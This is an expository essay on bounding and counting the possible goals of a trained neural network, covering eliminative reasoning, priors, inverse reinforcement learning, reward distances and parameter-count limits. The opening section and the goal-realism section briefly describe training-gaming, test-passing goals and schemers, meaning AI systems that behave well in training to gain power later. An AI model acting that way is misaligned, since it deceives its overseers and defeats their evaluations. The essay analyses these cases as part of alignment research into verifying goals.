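# Bounding the Possible Goals of a Trained Neural Network

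## Why ruling out rival goals requires a bound

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets these automatically. It starts them at random, runs the network on examples, scores the output, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After enough rounds, the output is good. The result is a policy, a rule that determines which action the system takes in each situation. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the situation is a stretch of text and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

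People often describe a policy by its goal, the outcome its actions tend to bring about across many situations. Developers of a coding assistant, for instance, want it to aim at working software. But training scores only behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the developers grade the assistant by running automatic tests on its code. An assistant that aims at working software will pass, but so will one that aims at passing tests, and so will one that aims at getting more computing time and writes good code only because bad code would get it retrained, which researchers call training-gaming. Nobody could tell these assistants apart on the training examples, but they might act very differently on a job that has no tests. A rival goal is any goal other than the intended one that fits what people have observed of the system so far.

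One way to argue that a network has the intended goal is to rule out every rival goal. This is hard, and most of the difficulty comes before the first test.

### Elimination as an argument

Elimination supports one hypothesis by ruling out its competitors. Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, adapts a version of this argument from the philosopher Alexander Bird. Its premises are that the phenomenon has an explanation, that only the listed hypotheses could explain it, and that evidence and background theory rule out all but one. The remaining hypothesis is then the explanation. Physicists reasoned this way about Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid. Their experiments ruled out convection currents and other outside disturbances, which left collisions with molecules as the explanation.

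The same argument about a network would have three premises. The first is that the network's good behaviour in training comes from some goal, which is already an assumption, since a network may have nothing that deserves the name. The second is that the goals on the list are the only ones that would produce that behaviour. The third is that tests exclude all of them except the intended one.

Eliminative reasoning is logically valid, but its conclusion depends on the list of rivals being complete. If the list is open-ended, an investigator can rule out ten million rivals without knowing how many remain, so the conclusion isn't even shown to be probable. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, divides the method into positing a set of possibilities and then eliminating members of it, and argues that no defender of the method has properly justified the first step.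 One defender, John Norton, recommends starting with a set so large that it almost surely contains the truth. McCoy replies that size isn't enough, because the set of every logical possibility that fits the evidence is large but yields nothing beyond the evidence itself. Another defender, Jon Dorling, suggests that an earlier round of elimination supplies the set, but the earlier round's set would need a source too.

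McCoy thinks evidence can fill the gap, partly through sustained attempts to construct alternatives. Woodward is more optimistic and holds that scientists can often exclude the alternatives with ordinary evidence, partly because they usually need a theory to hold only within some domain. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (Smeenk, 2026) examines decades of tests of general relativity and concludes that elimination finds the best-fitting account only within a limited regime, where distinct theories may give similar results. Tests in other regimes are needed to decide between them. This limit matters for networks because the training examples are one regime, and the rival goals fit them equally well. Smeenk also notes the common objection that unforeseen alternatives have overturned influential eliminative arguments.

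### Four kinds of hypothesis class

Whether we can ever finish ruling out rival goals depends on the hypothesis class, which is the set of every goal considered before any evidence comes in. There are four cases, and they behave very differently.

The easiest bound is a finite class of candidate goals. Suppose a warehouse robot learned to fetch a box that, in training, was always red, heavy, square and nearest the door. The robot might be pursuing any one of those four features. If those are the only candidates, ruling out three shows that the robot is pursuing the fourth.

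The members of a countably infinite class can be put in a single numbered list that never ends. For each whole number *n*, there is a possible robot that fetches the red box every day until day *n*, when it first does something else. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) constructs infinitely many minds in a similar way, by copying a mind whose favourite number is *N*, changing the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1, and repeating this for ever. Since Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program, and every program is a string of binary digits, the possible minds are countably infinite.

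Some classes are too large to list but still have a measure, a consistent way to assign each part a share of the whole. Suppose the robot trades speed against care, and the weight it gives to speed can be any real number from 0 to 1. No list contains all the real numbers in that range, but the weights between 0.2 and 0.3 make up a tenth of its length. Tests can narrow the range of possible weights, though never to a single point. That precision isn't needed if nearly equal weights lead to nearly equal behaviour.

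However, length is only one possible measure. Suppose we know only that the robot values care between one and three times as much as speed. If we spread the probability evenly over that ratio, the chance that it lies below 2 is one half. We can also describe the same goals by the inverse ratio, speed to care, which runs from 1/3 to 1. If we spread the probability evenly over that ratio instead, the same set of goals has a probability of three quarters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* presents this puzzle in its traditional form, with the volume and density of a liquid, alongside Joseph Bertrand's paradox of 1888. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and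 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. Many philosophers reply that the question is incomplete until somebody specifies how to draw the chord. That seems right, and it means that an investigator has to supply and defend a measure over goals.

The worst case is a class that is not well defined, such as "everything the network might care about." No rule determines what belongs to it, or whether pleasing the user and getting the user to report satisfaction are one goal or two. Such a class has no size or measure, so it is meaningless to claim to have eliminated half of it. Much informal discussion of AI systems' goals starts from a class of this kind.

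### Why an infinite list needs unequal weights

Under the standard rules of probability, the rivals on an infinite list cannot all have the same prior, the probability each gets before anyone counts the evidence, even if nothing favours one over another. The priors have to add up to exactly 1. If each rival had a prior of one in a million, the first million and one would already add up to more than 1, and any other positive value would fail in the same way at some point on the list. If each had a prior of zero, the whole list would add up to zero. Some theorists let every rival have a prior of zero by giving up the rule that infinitely many separate probabilities must sum to the probability of the whole. But then the true hypothesis also starts at zero, and no observation that had a positive probability of occurring can raise it.

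The robot that changes on day *n* raises a problem philosophers already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* defines an object as "gruen" if it is green before the *n*th day after January 1, 2030 and blue from then on. Every green emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are gruen", for every value of *n*. These statements all have the same grammatical form, so if form alone fixed their priors, the priors would all be equal. With infinitely many competitors, they would all approach zero, including the prior for "all emeralds are green".

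So some rivals have to start with less weight than others, and how much less strongly affects how quickly good behaviour raises confidence in the intended goal. Suppose the goal "always fetch the red box" has a prior of 1/2 and the rivals share the other half, where rival *n* first misbehaves on day *n*. Ten days of good behaviour exclude the first ten rivals. If the rivals' priors are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the infinitely many that still remain have a combined prior of only 1/2048, and the probability of the intended goal rises to 1024/1025, about 99.9%. If the priors shrink more slowly, as 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, with rival *n* getting 1/(2*n*(*n* + 1)), the same ten days raise it to only 11/12, about 92%. Reaching 1024/1025 with these priors takes 1,023 days of good behaviour.

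If the weights on a countable list sum to 1, some finite part of the list carries at least 99% of the probability, a longer finite part carries at least 99.9%, and so on, so the weights in effect bound the list.

### Keynes's limit on variety

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the first clear statement that induction needs such a limit, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Suppose that A has always come with B in the past, but that the next A could come with any of B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on without end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we then cannot say how likely B is, however long the record. Keynes's answer was the principle of limited independent variety, which holds that an object's qualities, however numerous, all arise from a finite number of underlying properties, which he called generators. Finitely many generators can form only finitely many groups of qualities,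 so there is some probability above zero that A and B belong to the same group, and repeated observation can raise that probability. Keynes required only a prior probability above zero that the principle holds.

Keynes saw a further problem that also applies to trained networks. One quality might arise from several different generators, as good behaviour might arise from several different goals. Keynes found no grounds for ruling this out, so he preferred conclusions of the form "the next A will probably be B" to "every A is B". Similarly, we could conclude that a network will probably behave well on the next task of a familiar kind. This conclusion is useful but much weaker than a claim about the network's goals.

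The standard objection is that nothing guarantees the limit, and Keynes largely conceded this. The principle is not an axiom of logic and nobody observes it directly, so the case for it rests on how repetitive experience has been, which is itself an inductive argument. Keynes denied that this was circular, because a more modest hypothesis could support the principle. But that hypothesis needs support too, and Keynes never identified where the chain of support would end.

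Possibilities are easier to bound for a trained network than for nature at large. Engineers know exactly how much memory the network takes up, so they can conclude without any postulate about the universe that its parameters have only finitely many possible settings. The objection still has some force, though, because this doesn't establish how those settings correspond to goals.

### Counting in bits

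Finite classes can still be enormous, so it helps to measure them by their bit count, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. A class of 2^50 rivals, roughly 1.1 quadrillion, has a bit count of 50. A test that excludes half the class removes exactly one bit. The warehouse robot's four candidate goals have a bit count of two. If the robot chooses between a box that is red and heavy and a box that is square and nearest the door, its choice rules out two candidates. A second choice, between boxes that each have one of the two remaining features, rules out one more candidate.

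If each test rules out half of the remaining rivals, narrowing a class of *N* rivals to one takes log₂ *N* tests, rounded up. Fifty tests are enough for 2^50 rivals, whereas checking them one at a time, at a million per second, would take more than 35 years. Doubling the class adds only one test. This count holds only if someone can find tests that split the class evenly, and real tests often don't.

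An early use of a finite bound in discussions of AI was meant to show how hopelessly large the class of possible minds is. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked readers to consider only minds that take a trillion bits or fewer to specify. He argued that a claim that *all* such minds behave in some way has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that *some* mind does has as many chances to be true, so we should distrust generalisations about what AIs will do. This is a fair warning against assuming that a machine must think like a person. But a trillion tests, each ruling out half the remaining possibilities, would be enough to single out one mind, and a machine running a million tests a second would finish in under twelve days. Nobody has such tests, but the calculation shows that the number of possible minds doesn't by itself determine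 how hard it is to narrow them down. We also can't infer from that number which minds training is likely to produce.

### A model with 8 billion parameters

Suppose a language model has 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and a context (the longest text it can take in at once) of one million tokens. Its parameters fill 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, about an eighth of Yudkowsky's trillion. The number format also resolves an old objection to Keynes, who proposed handling continuous quantities by dividing the line into a finite number of small segments and treating each as one alternative. Critics asked who decides how many segments there are. Here the hardware's 16-bit format determines the number, allowing at most 65,536 values for each parameter.

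Four things limit the goals that such a model could have. The first is its parameters, which are fixed in number and precision. The second is description length, since the network has to store the bits needed to specify a goal. The third is computation, since the network can perform a fixed number of sequential steps for each token and can draw further information from the million tokens of text while it runs. The fourth is the training data, which contain a finite amount of information and so can pick out a goal only in finite detail. These limits restrict different things, and to turn any of them into a number of rival goals, one first has to decide when two goals count as the same.

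## Choosing what to count as a distinct goal

Suppose the warehouse robot now works in a building with ten rooms and has four moves: north, south, east and west. The usual formal stand-in for a goal is a reward function, a rule that scores states or outcomes. Here it gives each room a real number, and the robot tries to collect the highest total over time, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Because each of the ten numbers can vary continuously, the possible reward functions form a ten-dimensional continuum. But a deterministic policy only names one move for each room, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible policies, a bit count of exactly 20.

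So the same robot has either infinitely many possible goals or about a million, depending on what we count as a distinct goal. The same problem arises for a language model.

### What speaks for each unit

The finest unit is the input-output function, meaning the exact output for every possible input. About 10^5,301,030 different texts would fill the context of the language model with 8 billion parameters, and the function gives a probability for every possible next token after each of them. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function requires no interpretation. But this unit is too fine for counting goals, because two networks compute different functions if one writes "large" in a single text where the other writes "big", and nobody would say that they have different goals.

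Policies can be coarser, because we may treat many texts as the same situation and ignore small differences in probability. People also care about policies most directly, since harm comes from what a system does. But policies don't carry over to new surroundings. If the owners move the robot to another building, a list of moves for the old ten rooms is useless, while knowing that the robot's goal is to reach the loading dock still helps us predict what it will do.

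Reward functions do carry over, as long as they score something that the new building also has. They draw some distinctions that don't matter, since doubling all ten numbers doesn't change what the robot does. They can also leave goals out. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) shows that some tasks fit no Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the latest step and not on the whole history. For example, there might be two rooms, each with a safe move and a risky one, and a designer who accepts any policy except taking the risk in both. If a reward function makes all three acceptable policies equally good and the best available, then the risky move must be as good as the safe one in each room, so taking both risks is also among the best policies. A small penalty for each risk solves this case, provided the acceptable policies needn't all score the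 same. But the paper also describes orderings of policies, and of whole sequences of events, that no Markov reward reproduces. A complete list of Markov reward functions would therefore omit some goals, which is a serious defect in an argument by elimination.

Another option is to count rankings of outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. It proves that a Markov reward can capture these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The preferences must compare every pair, contain no cycles, stay the same when both sides of a comparison are mixed with the same third option, rate some mix of the best and worst of any three options as equal to the middle one, and treat delay consistently. The reward is then unique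 apart from its scale, so counting rankings treats rewards that differ only in scale as the same goal. Bowling and colleagues also object to defining a goal as a policy, because achieving the goal would then only require carrying out the policy, without any intelligence to work out what to do.

Finally, one could count the goal descriptions inside the network, whatever form they take. The list might be short, since a network that already has a concept of the loading dock may need only a brief internal reference to it (a concept pointer) to make it a goal. These descriptions would cause the network's behaviour, so knowing them should help predict what it does in new situations. But this approach assumes that the network contains such descriptions.

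### The rewards consistent with a policy

If we count each reward function as a distinct goal, we can ask which ones a robot's behaviour rules out. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The ten-room robot's policy is optimal exactly when, in every room, the move it takes leads to at least as much expected future reward as each of the three other moves. This gives 30 inequalities, each linear in the ten rewards because the expected total under a fixed policy is a weighted sum of those rewards. The solutions form a cone with its tip at zero, so every positive multiple of a reward function in the set is also in the set.

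The all-zero reward function satisfies every inequality because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward. So even complete knowledge of the robot's policy can't rule out that the robot is indifferent to everything. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as sharply as possible. This is a sensible way to pick a useful answer, but it doesn't rule out the other reward functions that satisfy the inequalities.

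Researchers call this problem partial identifiability because the evidence narrows the candidates to a set of reward functions but not to a single one. Behaviour is more informative if the robot sometimes takes inferior moves, and takes them less often the worse they are. How often it takes each move then gives information about how much better one move is than another. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a standard model of such behaviour, with a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, two kinds of change to the reward remain undetectable.

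Two kinds of change to a reward function cannot be detected from a policy's behavior. The first, potential shaping, assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole path these additions cancel except for the starting state's potential, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount. The second changes the reward in situations that the policy never reaches. It is more worrying for a trained network, because those situations may arise after training. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the ambiguity can be resolved by observing behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. However, investigators would have to know that the goal stayed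 the same across those settings.

Estimating the whole set for a language model looks hopeless. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that in the worst case it takes at least as many observations of the expert (the agent whose reward is being inferred) as there are states. The proof uses a one-step problem with two actions, where the first action earns the same unknown amount in every state and the second earns nothing. The unknown amount could be anything from 0 to 1 if the expert always takes the first action, but it must be 0 if the expert takes the second action in even one state. An algorithm that skips a state can't tell these cases apart. Observing every state is feasible with ten rooms, but a language model has more than 10^5,301,030 possible contexts.

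The set is also infinite, so no algorithm can list all of it. Lazzati and colleagues instead propose checking one candidate at a time by measuring how far the expert's policy falls short of the best possible score under it. In their example, somebody chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0. Both lie outside the consistent set because they favour the cake, but the shortfall is only 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. Measuring the shortfall is useful for networks, which make mistakes even when pursuing a goal. However, it doesn't produce the candidates, and the all-zero reward still has a shortfall of zero.

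Researchers can also use the whole set without reducing it to one member. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a constraint and keep the reward functions that satisfy all of them. They simulate a person who values three kinds of object on a road, and ask how much more she values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence (one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of paths), the remaining reward functions give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, has the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the set could give an error of about 1.64.

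The range includes negative numbers, so six true and relevant pieces of evidence aren't even enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. More evidence would narrow the range, and that evidence needn't be perfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds the set of possible goals from several imperfect demonstrators, allowing for how far each may fall short of optimal, and cites earlier work in which extra imperfect demonstrations shrank the set.

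### Counting the patterns of preference

The count can be much smaller if the goal depends on only a few known features. Suppose the robot scores an outcome by multiplying its speed, care and energy use by fixed weights and adding the results. We show it 20 pairs of outcomes and record which it prefers in each. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 conceivable patterns of answers (coincidentally the same as the number of policies), but most of them don't fit any choice of weights.

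For *N* comparisons and *d* features, the number of patterns that do fit is

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d* − 1)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the general result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. It requires the comparisons to be in general position. With three features, this means that if we subtract the features of one outcome from those of the other in each pair, no three of the resulting vectors lie in a common plane through the origin. For 20 comparisons and 3 features, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 19 + 171) = 382.

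Each choice of weights is a point in three-dimensional space, and each comparison is a plane through the origin, with one answer on each side. All the weights in a region between the planes give the same answers, so the number of patterns is small because the planes create few regions. The first plane divides the space into two. When we add another plane, the earlier ones cross it in lines through the origin, and *n* such lines divide it into 2*n* wedges. Each wedge cuts one existing region in two, so the new plane adds 2*n* regions. After 20 planes there are 2 + 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 382 regions. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of comparisons, so even 1,000 comparisons allow only 999,002 patterns, out of 2^1000 conceivable ones.

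Complete rankings behave similarly. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, asks how many ways an art judge could rank *n* paintings by a weighted average of *d* attributes. The number of rankings, Q(*n*, *d*), is 2 when there are two paintings or only one attribute, and it grows according to Q(*n* + 1, *d*) = Q(*n*, *d*) + *n* × Q(*n*, *d* − 1). Weighted sums of three features can produce 1,742 of the 3,628,800 orderings of ten outcomes. The same method covers some goals that aren't weighted sums. Ranking outcomes by their distance from an ideal point, nearest or farthest first, is equivalent to adding one more feature, which raises the count to 18,990.

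These reductions are very large, but they depend on having few features. With ten features instead of three, 20 comparisons allow 524,288 patterns, half of the total, so assuming a weighted sum reduces the count by only one bit. With 20 features, the assumption rules out nothing. An investigator also has to know what the features are, and nobody has a list of them for a network whose goals could involve anything it has learned to represent.

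### Turning a continuum into a finite list

We don't need to distinguish reward functions that differ only slightly, so we could cover the continuum with finitely many representatives and count those. We would need a suitable measure of distance, because the ordinary one is misleading. Suppose one robot gets a reward of 1 at the loading dock, another gets 100, and neither gets any reward elsewhere. Their reward functions are 99 apart even though the goal is the same. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 at the dock are only 0.02 apart, even though one robot seeks the dock and the other avoids it.

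*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection and starts instead from a theorem about when two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way. They do so exactly when we can turn one into the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For Bowling and colleagues, reward functions that express the same goal can differ only in scale, because the preferences they consider rank every finite history. A ranking of policies in one environment contains less information, so more reward functions count as the same goal.

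An earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential shaping from both reward functions. It then takes the correlation ρ between them and computes √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when they match perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances also remove redistribution, divide each reward function by its size, and measure how far apart the results are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that a STARC distance is zero if and only if the two reward functions order policies in the same way.

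Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small STARC distance between two reward functions limits how much one can lose under the first by optimising the second. A large distance guarantees that a correspondingly large loss is possible. By their measure of loss, EPIC provides neither guarantee. Unlike EPIC, however, STARC depends on how actions lead to results in a particular environment. Suppose that in training, code passes its tests exactly when it works. Then "pass the tests" and "write working software" have a STARC distance of zero in training, but may be far apart in an environment with weaker tests. Anyone using STARC to treat two goals as one therefore has to compute it for the situations in which people will use the system.

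Once we have a distance between reward functions, we can count how many are meaningfully different. Suppose the standardised reward functions lie in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, and we want every one of them to be within 0.1 of some representative. We choose points in the ball that are at least 0.1 apart until no more fit. These points cover the ball, because any reward function farther than 0.1 from all of them could have been added. If we put a ball of radius 0.05 around each point, these small balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1.05. There are therefore at most (1.05/0.05)^10 = 21^10 representatives, or about 17 trillion, and specifying one of that many takes about 44 bits.

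Each additional dimension adds about 4.4 bits at this resolution, so a reward function with 1,000 independent features would take up to about 4,400 bits. Very few of the representatives would be close to any given goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) observes that under one STARC distance, almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart. This fits the general fact that two randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular.

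The choice of unit makes an enormous difference even for the ten-room robot:

| What counts as one goal | Number of possibilities | Bit count |
|---|---|---|
| The move in every room | 4^10 = 1,048,576 | 20 |
| The set of best moves in every room, with ties allowed | at most 15^10, about 577 billion | 39 |
| A reward function to within 0.1 | at most 21^10, about 17 trillion | 44 |
| A ranking of all 1,048,576 policies by their total reward | at most about 2^298 | 298 |
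| Any ranking of those policies | 1,048,576 factorial | 19.5 million |
| An exact reward function | uncountable | infinite |

Cover's recurrence gives the figure of 298 bits. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot visits each room, and only nine of these ten frequencies can vary independently. Almost all the reduction from 19.5 million bits therefore comes from assuming that the goal is a reward function on rooms, and Abel and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. The 44-bit list is longer than the list of policies because it separates reward functions that have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. These differences would matter if something blocked the best policy's route.

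### Is a goal a component or a summary of behaviour?

All of these counts treat a goal as something we can describe from outside. Researchers disagree about whether a goal is also a separate component of the network that causes its behaviour, a view called goal realism. The alternative is that a goal is a summary of behaviour. "The robot wants to reach the loading dock" is then a short description of what the robot does in many situations, and no part of the robot needs to correspond to it. *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises goal realism as part of its case against a counting argument about schemers, which are systems that behave well in order to gain power later. According to that argument, training will probably produce schemers because they could have so many different goals.

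Belrose and Pope mainly object that nothing justifies giving every possible goal equal weight. Belrose later argued that the most plausible defence of equal weights combines goal realism with a principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which permits equal weights only for the quantities that are most basic in explaining the rest. Goals might qualify if they are components that cause behaviour, but not if they only summarise it.

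The way training works gives some support to the summary view. The usual algorithms make some actions more likely and others less likely, and no term in their equations refers to a goal. Defenders of the component view reply that training can still produce a goal. A network that has to solve many kinds of problems may do so more efficiently with a single general search procedure, which can take different objectives, than with a separate solution for each problem. This is plausible, but the two sides have not agreed on definitions of "search" and "component" that would settle the matter.

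On the summary view, goals are groups of policies, so a network can't have more distinct goals than distinct policies, and two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation count as one. Bounding the goals then means bounding the behaviour and deciding which differences in it are important. On the component view, one counts the different contents that the component could hold. Two networks might behave the same way in every situation and still have different goals, which no behavioural test could reveal. That wouldn't matter much for safety if the behaviour were the same everywhere, but testers see only a small sample of situations. Looking inside the network might distinguish goals that testing on the sample can't.

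Recent experiments partially support the component view. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that navigates a grid towards a target. The model's internal activity contains a rough map showing the approximate positions of the model and the target, and its moves broadly fit that map. The study concludes that behavioural tests alone aren't enough to characterise how such agents pursue their objectives.

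Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, go further by intervening on the internal activity. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and looked for activity that specified the next task. They found it in 122 attention heads, parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They could use these heads to get a correct description of the next task more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write the code for it. When they copied the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same task in C++. So this activity specifies the task separately from how to do it, as one would expect of a goal component.

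But the model doesn't store a fixed goal in one place. When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the instructions, other heads compensated and performance stayed largely intact. It fell sharply only when they cut off 250. The model also frequently rereads the instructions and works out what remains to be done, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token. When the researchers made the 250 heads read different instructions partway through, the model switched to the new task about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the activity counts as a goal on accounts that require only an explicit content that causes behaviour, but not on accounts that require one state to last until the goal is achieved.

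These are short-term goals that a user wrote into the prompt, so the experiments don't show whether training gives a model lasting goals of its own in the same form. They do complicate the count, because the parameters here supply a mechanism for pursuing many goals and the prompt supplies the particular one. A limit on what the parameters can store therefore doesn't by itself limit what the model may pursue.

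## The limit from parameter count and numerical precision

A network's parameters and program code determine what it computes for any given prompt. Training changes only the parameters, so the number of possible parameter settings limits how many different networks training could produce. A network with *N* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bN*) settings, so it can compute at most 2^(*bN*) functions from inputs to outputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call this the discretization trick. A class of rules with *d* real-valued parameters is infinite in theory, but a computer that stores each parameter in 64 bits can represent at most 2^(64*d*) of them.

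For the language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, the ceiling is 1.28 × 10^11 bits. The number of possible parameter settings has about 38.5 billion decimal digits, but it is still tiny compared with the number of conceivable behaviours. About 10^5,301,030 texts fill the model's context, and choosing one of 200,000 tokens to follow each text takes about 17.6 bits. Specifying an arbitrary rule for choosing the next token therefore takes more than 10^5,301,031 bits. With only 128 billion bits, the network can implement almost none of these rules.

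The limit also applies to goals if the prompt is fixed. If goals are summaries of behaviour, there can't be more goals than functions. If they are components, the parameters determine what each component contains, so there can't be more goals than parameter settings. In both cases, specifying one of the possible goals takes at most 1.28 × 10^11 bits.

### Settings that duplicate each other

Many parameter settings give the same function, so we can subtract some duplicates. We can also exclude the few bit patterns that aren't usable numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 of the 65,536 patterns stand for infinity or "not a number". Excluding them from every parameter lowers the ceiling by about 45 million bits, or 0.035%.

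Other duplicates come from reordering. A layer of a network contains hidden units, each of which computes one number from the previous layer's output and passes it on. If two units in a layer trade places and take their incoming and outgoing connections with them, the parameters sit in different positions in memory but the function is the same. A layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096 factorial orderings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 43,000. Even if the model had 32 such layers, reordering would remove only 1.4 million bits, about a thousandth of one percent of the total. (Computers round as they add, so a new order can change the last digits of a sum. Some of these duplicates are therefore only approximate.)

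Rescaling gives further duplicates in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Bfloat16 has room for at most 254 different powers of two, so these duplicates lower the limit by at most 8 bits per unit, or about 33,000 bits for a layer of 4,096 units.

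Counting the distinct functions exactly would require checking every parameter setting, which is possible only for tiny networks. Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, did this for networks with 12 parameters, one input and one output. They gave each parameter two possible values (−1 and 1) or three (−1, 0 and 1). First they counted the distinct formulas, leaving the activation function unspecified. Then they chose a specific activation function, such as ReLU, ran each network on 1,001 inputs between −1 and 1, and counted the distinct outputs.

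| Hidden units | Values per parameter | Settings | Settings divided by orderings | Distinct formulas | Distinct ReLU functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 4 | 2 | 4,096 | 171 | 330 | 41 |
| Two layers of 2 | 2 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,128 | 147 |
| One layer of 4 | 3 | 531,441 | 22,143 | 27,405 | 277 |
| Two layers of 2 | 3 | 531,441 | 132,860 | 132,921 | 689 |

Szymanski and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the number of settings divided by the number of orderings, up to a constant factor. The constant is needed because the exact number of formulas is always above the plain quotient. Swapping two units with identical parameters doesn't produce a new setting, so dividing by all the orderings gives too low a count. Identical units become rarer as each parameter gets more possible values, and with 65,536 values the quotient should be very accurate.

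There are far fewer ReLU functions than formulas. A ReLU unit whose input is never positive always outputs zero, so its outgoing connection makes no difference, and weights of 1 and −1 often cancel. In the first row of the table, 12 bits of parameters yield only 5.4 bits' worth of functions.

We can't assume that the same proportion holds for a large language model. Cancellations are common when every weight is 1 or −1 and the only input is a number between −1 and 1, but they should be much rarer with finer weights and varied inputs. Near-duplicates must be very common in large networks, since many small changes to the parameters hardly affect behaviour, but to count them we would have to measure how much of the nearby parameter space produces similar behaviour. Excluding the exact duplicates that we can count still leaves a ceiling of 1.28 × 10^11 bits to three significant figures.

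### Parameters with unlimited precision

One weakness of this ceiling is that it depends on the number format. Copying the same parameters into a 32-bit format doubles the ceiling to 2.56 × 10^11 bits without changing what the network does. Learning theorists therefore also use a measure that works when the parameters are exact real numbers.

Suppose the warehouse robot accepts a box if its weight lies between two limits, each of which can be any real number. There are infinitely many such rules. For two boxes of different weights, these rules can produce all four patterns of answers: accept both, only the lighter, only the heavier, or neither. With three boxes, no rule accepts the lightest and the heaviest while rejecting the middle one. A class of rules *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers on that set. The class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis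 (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, which is 2 for the robot's weight limits.

Any *m* inputs have only 2^*m* patterns of yes and no answers, so even an infinite class produces finitely many. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a much lower limit once *m* exceeds the VC dimension *d*. It states that the number of patterns is at most

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *d*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. For ten boxes and the robot's weight limits, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, out of 1,024 conceivable patterns. As *m* increases, the limit grows roughly like *m* to the power *d*, while the number of conceivable patterns doubles with each new input.

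The proof shows that a class never produces more patterns on a set of inputs than the number of subsets it shatters, counting the empty subset. This is easy to check for one input. For a larger set, we set one input aside and assume the claim holds for smaller sets. The number of patterns on the whole set is the number of patterns on the remaining inputs, plus the number of those that are compatible with both answers on the input we set aside. The first number is at most the number of shattered subsets that leave out that input. The second number comes from pairs of rules that disagree only about that input, so any subset of the remaining inputs that these rules shatter is still shattered when we add the input back. The second number is therefore at most the number of shattered subsets that include the input, and the total is at most the number of all shattered subsets. No shattered subset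 has more than *d* members, so the total is also at most the value of the formula, which counts all subsets of that size or smaller.

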